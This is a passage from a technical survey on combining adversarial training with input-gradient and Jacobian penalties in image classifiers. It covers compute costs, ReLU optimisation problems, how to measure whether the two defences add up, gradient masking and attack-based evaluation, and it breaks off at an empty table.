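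The penalty can also take forms other than the norms discussed above. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) combined adversarial training with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm over all inputs instead of the average. Jakubovitz and Giryes tried penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer, which had 1,024 outputs instead of 10, so they had to cut the batch from 500 images to 50. The results were worse under most attacks.

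### One training step

Whatever the choices, a step runs in this order:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack, FGSM or PGD, on the images that need perturbing.
3. Detach the perturbed images, so that the software treats them as fixed data when it later differentiates the loss.
4. Run the network on the clean and the perturbed images, and average the two losses with weights 1 − a and a.
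5. Compute the penalty at x̃, keeping a record of how it depends on the weights.
6. Add λ times the penalty to the loss, differentiate the sum with respect to the weights, and update them.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained this way with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and an equal mix of clean and perturbed losses. They detached the perturbations because training could otherwise lower the loss by weakening the attack. They also computed the FGSM step from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. A perturbation made with the true label can reveal that label, so a network may learn to classify adversarial examples better than clean images, a problem known as label leaking. The penalty still used the true label, which they suspected caused slight label leaking in their combined networks.

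### Three ways to compute the penalty

Step 5 is the difficult one because the penalty is itself a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again. In ordinary training, a forward pass runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. In double backpropagation, the software also records the backward pass from the loss to the pixels, computes the penalty from the resulting gradient, and differentiates through the whole record. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth. The method never builds the full matrix of second derivatives, and according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), it takes only a few lines in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

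Etmann counted the matrix multiplications and convolutions that each method needs. A network with L layers takes 2L − 1 of them per ordinary training step and 4L − 1 with an input-gradient penalty, so the penalty roughly doubles the work. An exact Jacobian penalty is much more expensive because every class score needs its own gradient. With K classes the count is

$$2L-1+K(3L-1)$$

With ten layers and ten classes, ordinary training takes 19 operations, training with the input-gradient penalty takes 39, and training with the exact Jacobian penalty takes 309. For ReLU networks, Etmann could sum over the classes before the last pass, which reduces the 309 to 219. Jakubovitz and Giryes say their Jacobian penalty adds one backpropagation step, but that fits an input-gradient penalty better than one that needs K gradients.

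Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating twice. They compute the input gradient g once, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and detach d. They then move the image a short distance h along d and measure how much the loss changes:

$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side contains only two ordinary losses, so a standard backward pass gives its derivative with respect to the weights. Detaching d is harmless for small h because the gradient is already the steepest direction, so turning d slightly would not change the slope to first order. For ℓ∞ attacks they instead use d = sign(g)/√D, where D is the number of pixel values, and the formula then estimates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by D.

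They set h to 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, so the penalty still applies essentially at the clean image. Minimising the estimate has the useful side effect of discouraging curvature between x and x + hd, because the estimate's error depends on how far the loss departs from a straight line over that short distance. Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. A third option is forward-mode differentiation, which carries the slope along d through the network alongside the values. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* notes that it gives the exact slope in a single pass and needs no second backward pass.

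Hoffman and colleagues dealt with the cost of the Jacobian penalty by estimating it. They draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of class scores and use the identity

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^{\top}J\|_2^2\big]$$

The vector vᵀJ is the gradient of the number v·z, so one backward pass to the pixels computes it. The squared lengths of vᵀJ for any K perpendicular directions add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so one random direction captures 1/K of it on average. A single draw can be far off for one image, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With n draws per image and B images, the relative error is of order 1/√(nB), or about 10% for one draw and a batch of 100. On MNIST, networks trained with one draw, three draws and the exact penalty had almost the same clean accuracy and Jacobian norm.

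The direction has to be random. *ROAD* (2026), on image generators, points out that a penalty on the gradient of the average output vanishes when the gradients of the separate outputs cancel. It penalises the Jacobian instead, using a random estimator, again to reduce computation.

| Method | Penalty | Reported training time, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Input gradient | 2.5 times on ImageNet |
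| Finite differences (Finlay and Oberman) | Input gradient | 2.5 times on CIFAR-10, 1.6 to 1.7 times on ImageNet |
| One random projection (Hoffman and colleagues) | Jacobian | 1.3 times on MNIST, about 2 times on CIFAR-10 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks and hardware differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but none takes much more than twice as long as ordinary training.

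### Why ReLU networks make the penalty awkward

A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0. Take a network with one pixel x and one ReLU, whose score is

$$z = c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$$

The derivative of the score with respect to x is cw while wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so a squared penalty is either c²w² or 0. Lowering the bias b until the ReLU switches off would remove the penalty, but the penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the switch and undefined at the switch. Gradient descent on the penalty can therefore shrink c and w but cannot change b. If some other update switches the ReLU on or off, the penalty jumps between 0 and c²w².

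In deep ReLU networks, a penalty on the class scores also sends no gradient to any bias. An input-gradient penalty does reach the biases, because it contains the prediction error p − y, but it still jumps whenever a ReLU switches. Etmann argued that this matters little in practice, since the jumps occur in different places for each image in a batch and averaging produces a nearly smooth function. Etmann demonstrated this with a 61-parameter network fitted to a sine curve.

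Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a strong input-gradient penalty works much worse with ReLUs than with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, on ImageNet with each activation. With the penalty, the ReLU version reached 16.9% clean and 6.8% robust accuracy, compared with 60.3% and 30.0% for the GELU version. Under adversarial training, the two versions differed in robust accuracy by only about one percentage point. A strong penalty can therefore fail on a ReLU network because the optimiser cannot minimise it. Weaker penalties seem to cause less trouble, as Finlay and Oberman, Hoffman and colleagues, and Jakubovitz and Giryes all trained ReLU networks successfully. Most experiments that combine the two defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use ReLUs, so a disappointing result may reflect a penalty that was hard to optimise.

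### Where and when to apply the penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes reported that the penalty worked best when computed at the original images. They also tried computing it at perturbed images and at points where the Jacobian norm is largest, but they published no numbers for the comparison and left the explanation to later work. Their finding fits the argument that a penalty at perturbed images mostly has the same effect as a larger perturbation budget.

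Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to PGD-perturbed images instead. They fine-tuned an adversarially trained network this way for one epoch (one pass through the training set), and robust accuracy rose slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%. They did not fine-tune the same network with the penalty on clean images, so the result does not show which choice is better.

The penalty can apply from the first step or, as in Jakubovitz and Giryes's main experiments, only in a second phase. The two-phase approach can harden an existing network and limits the extra computation to the second phase. On MNIST, it also gave slightly higher clean accuracy (98.44% against 98.35% for the Jacobian penalty) and a slightly greater distance to the nearest adversarial example than applying the penalty from the start, for all three kinds of penalty they tried. However, a second phase makes training longer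 unless the first is shortened.

Adding the gradient penalty late is risky because, when it suddenly applies to an ordinarily trained network, it can dominate the loss. On ImageNet, the input gradients of such networks were around a hundred times larger than those of adversarially trained ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who started from an ordinarily trained network, needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Without these precautions, performance crashed, even in networks without ReLUs. Running adversarial training first should reduce this risk, since the gradients are already small when the penalty is added.

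### What a combined step costs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted 2 passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, 5 with an input-gradient penalty and 8 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update takes another two, so adversarial training with k steps costs 2k + 2 passes. Extending their count to the combination gives the following estimates:

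| Passes per batch | 1 attack step | 3 attack steps | 7 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Plus the clean loss and a penalty at the clean image | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Plus a penalty at the perturbed image only | 7 | 11 | 19 |

A penalty at the clean image more than doubles the compute needed for single-step training but adds less than a third to that of seven-step training. The single-step combination takes 9 passes, or 7 if FGSM and the penalty share the gradient at the clean image, which both need. Three-step adversarial training without a penalty takes 8, so the single-step combination has to beat multi-step training, not just FGSM training, to justify its compute. With seven steps, the compute used for the penalty would be enough for two more attack steps.

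The number of passes is only a rough guide to training time. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman needed 2.1 hours for ordinary training, 5.2 hours with the finite-difference ℓ1 penalty, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours for seven-step adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore took five to six times as long as ordinary training, compared with the eight times expected from the pass count. One likely reason is that the attack needs derivatives for the pixels but not the weights. If the times for the two defences add up, a run with both would take 16 to 17 hours.

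Applying the penalty less often would reduce the overhead. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalised a different norm of the Jacobian, without adversarial training, and updated the penalty only once every few steps. The extra training time became negligible, and the method still outperformed the other penalties in the comparison.

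## How can one test whether the two defences add up?

The statement that two defences add up can mean any of four things. For a given attack and test budget, the combination may

- have higher robust accuracy than either defence alone at the same ε and λ,
- still have higher robust accuracy when each defence alone gets its own best ε or λ,
- have higher robust accuracy than either defence at equal clean accuracy, or for equal compute,
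- improve on an undefended network by at least as much as the two separate improvements put together.

Showing that the combination beats each defence alone at fixed settings is the easiest test, but it gives the weakest evidence that the two add up. To first order, adding a matching gradient-norm penalty acts like training with a larger perturbation budget, so the combination may win only because its training was stronger overall. The control is adversarial training alone at a range of training perturbation budgets, all tested at one fixed budget, and the penalty alone at a range of weights.

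Retuning can favour the combination because the combination has two settings to tune, while each defence alone has one. Trying five values of each setting takes 25 runs for the combination but only five for each defence alone. The best of 25 noisy results tends to beat the best of five, even when the settings make no difference. Choosing the settings on validation images and then retraining with new random seeds removes most of this advantage.

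Clean accuracy matters because both defences can reduce it while improving robustness. A combination that gains two points of robust accuracy and loses three points of clean accuracy may just be further along the same trade-off. A fair test is to plot clean against robust accuracy for every setting and check whether the combination lies above the curve for adversarial training alone. The test should also account for compute, since single-step training with a penalty takes about as many passes as three-step training without one.

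### Four models and the interaction

Testing whether the gains themselves add up takes four models with the same architecture, data and training schedule. One has no defence, one has adversarial training, one has the penalty, and one has both. If R is robust accuracy under the same attack, the interaction is the combination's gain minus the sum of the separate gains:

$$I = (R_{\text{both}}-R_{\text{none}}) - \big[(R_{\text{adv}}-R_{\text{none}})+(R_{\text{pen}}-R_{\text{none}})\big]$$

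An interaction of zero means the gains add exactly. A positive interaction means the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, and a negative one means it is smaller.

In a hypothetical study, robust accuracy is 0% with no defence, 45% with adversarial training, 35% with the penalty and 48% with both. The separate gains sum to 80 points, but the combination gains 48, so the interaction is −32 points, even though the combined model is the most robust of the four.

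The sum was not a realistic target here, because it counts an image twice if each defence alone would protect it. If the two defences protected images independently, one would expect the combination to reach 1 − 0.55 × 0.65, or about 64%. If the penalty protected only images that adversarial training already protects, one would expect 45%. Clean accuracy is also a ceiling, because an image that the model gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robust. For example, a combination with 78% clean accuracy could not reach 80% robust accuracy.

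The penalty can therefore be useful even if the interaction is negative. The three extra points could be worth having if no retuned version of adversarial training reaches 48%. The interaction can also be zero when the defences do not complement each other. If robust accuracy rises in proportion to ε + λ over some range, the gains add perfectly, but a larger training budget ε would achieve the same gain as the penalty. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the combination with retuned versions of each defence alone.

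### The choice of scale

The sign of the interaction can depend on what one measures. Suppose every image lies 2/255 from its nearest adversarial example when the network is undefended, and each defence adds 4/255 to this distance, whether or not the other is present.

| Measure | Neither | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2/255 | 6/255 | 6/255 | 10/255 | 0 |
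| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −100 points |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

Together, the defences increase the distance to the decision boundary by exactly the sum of their separate increases. At the smaller budget they appear redundant, while at the larger one neither appears to work alone but the combination appears to work perfectly. Real images lie at many different distances from the boundary, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of about 0% at 8/255, so a weak defence can increase these distances without changing the measured accuracy.

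Statisticians often deal with floors and ceilings by switching to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). That fails here because the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity. Replacing the 0% with a small positive value makes the interaction depend on the value chosen. In the invented study, the interaction on this scale is −3.9 with 1% and −8.5 with 0.01%. It is safer to report robust accuracy over a range of budgets and give the interaction at several of them.

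### Average distance against robust accuracy

Some studies of gradient penalties report the relative adversarial distance ρ instead of robust accuracy. ρ is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, divided by the size of the input and averaged over inputs. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose every image is 6/255 from its nearest adversarial example for model A, while for model B half the images are at 2/255 and half at 12/255. B has the larger average distance (7/255), but at a perturbation budget of 4/255 its robust accuracy is 50% and A's is 100%. At a budget of 8/255, B's is still 50% and A's falls to 0%.

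If misclassified images count as distance zero, the average distance is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Protection at budgets far beyond any plausible attack therefore counts as much as protection at the budget of interest. Dividing by the size of each input, as ρ does, changes how much each image counts but does not fix this problem.

Such crossings occur in real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets. A network with adversarial training had robust accuracies of 62% at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. With an added regulariser that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, the accuracies were 58%, 37% and 16%. Someone who tested only at 1/255 would conclude that the regulariser hurts robustness,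 even though it doubles robust accuracy at 8/255. They also proved that, for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

Leaderboards have the same weakness, because their rankings can change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved the ℓ2 budget away from its usual value on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences shifted by at least five places.

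### Gradient masking

These comparisons assume that the attack works about equally well on all four models. Gradient masking breaks that assumption. It occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks, so that the model looks robust when it is not. A gradient penalty creates this risk because it changes the gradients that most attacks follow.

Training can shrink the input gradient by flattening the class scores, which is the intended effect, or by making the network more confident. In the earlier logistic example, multiplying the score by ten changes no prediction, and the image is still safe up to a budget of exactly 0.2. But the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient falls from 1.19 to about 0.0000002, so the penalty almost disappears.

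A gradient this small can also stop an attack outright. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes exactly 0. Its sign is then also 0, so PGD's steps don't change the input. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of machine learning for voting, traced such zero gradients to networks that gave one class a probability of 1.

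Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss left it with 78.9% robust accuracy, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the class scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective. Their full set of attacks lowered robust accuracy to 40.2%.

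A Jacobian penalty prevents this, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm by a hundred. But the penalty can still leave the network steep a little further from the images, and single-step adversarial training can train a network to make FGSM fail. A combination of the two defences can therefore mask gradients in more than one way, which would bias the comparison with a cleanly trained baseline.

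### What each attack can show

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget. A failed one proves very little, and the common attacks fail in different ways:

| Attack | How it searches | Main weakness as a measuring tool |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step of the full budget | Misses adversarial examples wherever the loss curves |
| PGD | Many gradient steps within the budget | Depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss |
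| DeepFool | Repeated steps towards the nearest boundary of a linearised model | Can overestimate the distance, sometimes by a lot |
| Transfer attack | Reuses adversarial examples made for another network | The examples may not carry over |
| Square Attack | Random changes, guided only by the class scores | Often weaker than gradient attacks on models without masking |
| AutoAttack | Four different attacks in sequence | Fixed settings, not adapted to the defence |

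Accuracy under FGSM is nearly worthless as evidence for a combination that uses FGSM in training. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with single-step adversarial training was 94.5% accurate under FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy of 91.7%. Under five-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 0.25%.

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction instead of staying within a set budget. One run gives a distance for every image, and the share of images whose distance exceeds a given budget estimates robust accuracy at that budget. Scionis and colleagues stress that these distances are upper bounds on the true minimum, and that different attacks, or different settings of one attack, can return different distances for the same image. A penalty that misleads DeepFool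 into overestimating the distances therefore raises ρ without making the model harder to fool.

Croce and Hein found three faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, it ignores how many steps it has left, and it does not react when progress stops. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a ratio of score differences:

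$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. A constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out, so extreme confidence no longer hides the gradient.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes, then FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and finally Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using different attacks matters because each one overstates robust accuracy on some networks. Relative to the best single attack, the overstatement on each attack's worst network was 89 points for cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for the DLR version. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust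 accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them.

AutoAttack was still the standard in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). RobustBench excludes classifiers that are randomised, have zero gradients or run an optimisation for each prediction, since these features often obstruct attacks without making the classifier more robust. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence and are sometimes necessary. Croce and colleagues describe a network that kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but fell to 7.4% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. Scionis and colleagues found that their own ensembles of minimum-norm attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they tested.

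Several results should make one suspect gradient masking:

- A transfer or gradient-free attack succeeds more often than one that uses the model's own gradients.
- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, or robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy.
- The attack does not get stronger with more steps or a larger budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses the number of steps as a check.
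- PGD works best with a huge step size, which turns it into something close to random search.
- The model is almost 100% confident on nearly every image.

### A penalty that passed the usual checks

The warning signs can be absent even when robustness is badly overstated. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) derives a penalty from the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss, so it covers curvature as well as slope. The first version of the penalty was computed at the clean image and clearly masked gradients. Average confidence was 99.99%, and robust accuracy was 89.2% under 20-step PGD but 2.9% under a transfer attack.

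To fix this, they moved both the loss and the penalty to an image perturbed by one gradient step, with half the budget. That makes the final version of SOAR a combination of single-step adversarial training and a second-order penalty. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with ten-step adversarial training, averaging over three networks for each method:

| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|
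| PGD, 20 steps | 42.9% | 56.1% |
| Transfer from an undefended network | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 47.3% | 68.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 39.0% | 18.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| Square Attack | 47.8% | 35.9% |

Under the first four attacks, SOAR looks clearly better. It also passes two standard tests for gradient masking, because neither the transfer attack nor SimBA beats PGD. Under the other three attacks, SOAR does worse, and the DLR attack alone puts it more than 20 points behind. Ma and colleagues suggested that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks or may partly mask gradients. They noted that some robustness remained, which complete masking would not explain.

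Penalties do not always fail this way. In the same study, the first-order version's robust accuracy dropped only from 32.3% under PGD to 27.6% under the DLR attack. A model trained with a different penalty, on curvature alone, had a published robust accuracy of 41.4%, and Croce and Hein measured 38.5% with AutoAttack.

### JARN and its re-evaluation

Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, or JARN, show how an apparently additive result can come about. The input gradients of robust networks tend to resemble the image, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. JARN trains for this resemblance. A small adaptor network maps the classifier's input gradient to the pixel range of an image, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these converted gradients from real images. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator. Training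 needs this extra term only for the last quarter of the epochs. JARN regularises what the gradient looks like rather than directly penalising its norm, but it raises the same testing problem.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* includes all four models for CIFAR-10 and one with seven-step adversarial training. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
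|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.0% | 0% | not given |
| Single-step adversarial training | 91.7% | 0.01% | 267 |
| JARN | 93.9% | 15.5% | 217 |
| JARN and single-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 46.7% | 294 |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% | 704 |

These figures give an interaction of +31 points, so the combined gain is far larger than the additive one the paper describes. But single-step adversarial training had failed almost completely, so the large interaction may only mean that JARN prevented this failure. The failure can also be prevented without a gradient penalty. The single-step method in *Fast is better than free* has no such penalty, and its published robust accuracy was 46.1% on a smaller network, later measured at 43.2% with AutoAttack. Using 46.1% for single-step training changes the interaction from +31 to −15. This is only a rough comparison, because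 the networks and attacks differ, but it shows how much the interaction depends on the quality of the single-defence baseline.

Compared with seven-step adversarial training, the combination gained 0.8 points of robust accuracy, lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and took less than half the time. This is a respectable result when the methods are compared on compute, but it does not show an advantage at equal clean accuracy.

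Croce and Hein then retrained JARN without adversarial training, using the released code. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 0.26%, compared with the published 15.5%. Even plain PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, reduced it to 1.9%. The retraining could explain some of the difference from the published figure, but the longer attack probably explains most of it. Square Attack alone left the same network with 71.4% robust accuracy, and FAB alone left it with 58.1%.

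The original study checked for gradient masking by testing whether transfer attacks beat PGD. They did not, yet JARN had almost no robustness. This check can reveal masking if the transfer attack is strong, but it cannot rule masking out.

Croce and Hein did not test the combination, so its 46.7% still comes from 20-step PGD. Replacing JARN's 15.5% with their 0.26% would not correct the interaction. It would raise the interaction to +46 points, but only because one model had faced a stronger attack than the others. Measuring the interaction requires running the same attack on all four models.

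### Seeds, error bars and reporting

Two networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds will give somewhat different results, and the interaction combines this noise from all four kinds of model. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and there are n networks of each kind, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√n, compared with √2·s/√n for the difference between two kinds. With s = 0.5 points and three seeds, the interaction's standard error is about 0.6 points, so one could not distinguish an interaction of one point from zero.

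The choice of test images also adds error. For a robust accuracy of 48%, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. Because all four models are tested on the same images, the confidence interval for the interaction should be calculated by resampling the images many times, keeping the four results for each image together, and recalculating the interaction each time.

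Whether masking occurs can also depend on the seed. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some runs of TRADES had much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, while others with the same settings did not. In the affected runs, Square Attack was stronger than PGD. An average over seeds would obscure such failures, so each run needs to be tested separately with a strong attack.

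A convincing study of the combination would report:

- clean and robust accuracy for all four models, with ε, λ and the number of attack steps used in training;
- adversarial training alone at several training budgets and the penalty alone at several weights, with settings chosen on validation images;
- the training time of every model;
- AutoAttack results for all four models, along with longer PGD runs and an attack adapted to the penalty;
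- robust accuracy at several test budgets, with the interaction and its scale stated for each;
- results for every seed, and an interval for the interaction itself.

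## How robust is a model trained with the penalty alone?

In direct comparisons, a gradient penalty alone comes within two percentage points of multi-step adversarial training at small budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it falls behind by 2 to 13 points. The gap depends largely on the network's activation functions and on how training computes the penalty.

A small gap in robust accuracy suggests that the two defences protect mostly the same images, in which case combining them would add little. This isn't proof, because two networks with equal robust accuracy can fail on different images.

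### ReLU networks on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman compared the defences on a ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network with ReLUs. They penalised the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, estimated with finite differences, and used seven-step PGD for adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images. Converted from error rates, their results were:

| Training | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
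|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 77.1% | 54.0% |

At 2/255, the better penalised network is 1.7 points behind the best adversarially trained one. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance could explain this gap, but not the 12.7-point gap at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman described adversarial training as better by about 5% at both budgets, but at 8/255 this is true only of the network adversarially trained at 2/255.

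They ran four attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation using a loss based on the decision boundary, and the LogBarrier attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while staying misclassified. The fourth, the Boundary attack, also starts from a misclassified image but needs only the predicted labels, so misleading gradients don't affect it. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack did so for a significant share, so using PGD alone would have overstated robustness. They did not run the targeted DLR attack, which later exposed SOAR's weakness.

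Finlay and Oberman also looked for evidence of robustness that did not depend on attacks. They applied their three-part condition for robustness, estimating the linearisation error from samples. For the λ = 1 network, this gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the classification error at perturbation size 8/255. Attacks of that size produced an error of 58.7%, so the estimated bound fails on some images.

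Their second check was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates a distance within which that answer cannot change. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, it certified 37% of images for a network trained with an ℓ2 penalty, compared with 8% for an undefended network and 57% for one that other researchers had trained adversarially for smoothing. Gradient masking cannot inflate these certificates, so the penalty seems to give some real protection, though the certificates apply to the noisy vote rather than the original network.

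They never trained a network with both defences, so their results show only how far apart the two are.

### How finite differences changed the result

The penalised network reached 41.3% robust accuracy in large part because of how Finlay and Oberman computed the penalty. Their 2019 preprint gives a finite-difference step of h = 0.01 for all the CIFAR-10 networks, but the 2021 journal version lists h = 0.1 for this one. The journal version also reports results for other steps and for double backpropagation, which computes the gradient exactly. All the networks below have λ = 1. The second column converts h into a change per pixel, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

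| Computation | Change per pixel | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | none | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| h = 0.0001 | 0.0005/255 | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| h = 0.001 | 0.005/255 | 61.2% | 21.4% |
| h = 0.01 | 0.05/255 | 73.5% | 30.1% |
| h = 0.1 | 0.46/255 | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| h = 1 | 4.6/255 | 54.1% | 16.1% |

With a finite-difference step of h = 0.01, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 hardly changed the robust accuracy at 8/255 (29.6% against 30.1%). Increasing the step to 0.1 added 11 percentage points. The exact penalty gave less than half the robust accuracy of the best finite-difference version.

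One likely reason is that finite differences also discourage curvature, and a longer step does so over a greater distance. A longer step can cross into neighbouring linear pieces of the ReLU network, so training also reduces steep slopes just beyond the image. At h = 1 the step may be too long, because the network can keep the loss low at the end of the step while the loss rises in between. Single-step adversarial training can fail in the same way.

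The ℓ2 results show the same pattern. With double backpropagation, which computes the penalty exactly, and λ = 1, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.15, barely above the undefended network's 0.12. With finite differences it was 0.81. The exact penalty had hardly flattened the network. The average gradient length of Finlay and Oberman's score-difference loss was 3.05 without a defence, 2.75 with the exact penalty and 0.35 with finite differences. Training may have reduced the exact penalty by making predictions more confident instead of flattening the class scores.

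The finite-difference network's 0.81 is even higher than the 0.74 of the network adversarially trained at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the penalty matched the ℓ2 test. The penalised network was also less accurate on clean images.

On this ReLU network, a penalty computed only at the clean image is a poor substitute for adversarial training. The version that came close to matching it evaluates the loss at a slightly perturbed image, which makes it a little like single-step adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget.

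### Smooth activations and ImageNet

An exact penalty can do much better in a network with smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image in small patches and uses GELUs, on ImageNet. They started from ordinarily trained weights and trained for another 100 epochs, either with an ℓ1 input-gradient penalty at clean images or with three-step adversarial training at 4/255. AutoAttack gave these robust accuracies:

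| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step adversarial training | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255 and took 63% of the training time per batch (1.85 seconds against 2.94). Its near-parity at 1/255 is meaningful because the undefended network misclassifies every image under an attack of that size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cautioned, though, that adversarial training with smaller perturbations might do better at 1/255 and 2/255.

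A larger λ narrowed the gap at 4/255 but did not close it. Training for thirty more epochs with a stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy. Under 100-step PGD, the gap grew with the perturbation budget but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

These results also hold up under the tests that SOAR failed. The penalised network's robust accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD and just over two points lower, at 51.6%, under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network were much less effective, leaving the penalised network's accuracy at 63.6%. Doubling the steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08.

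The ResNet-50 comparison, in which a strong penalty worked with GELUs but not with ReLUs, was a controlled test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained network and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs, another smooth activation. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each network for three epochs, and did the same for a copy that kept its ReLUs. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each defence. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was:

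| Activation | Penalty | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
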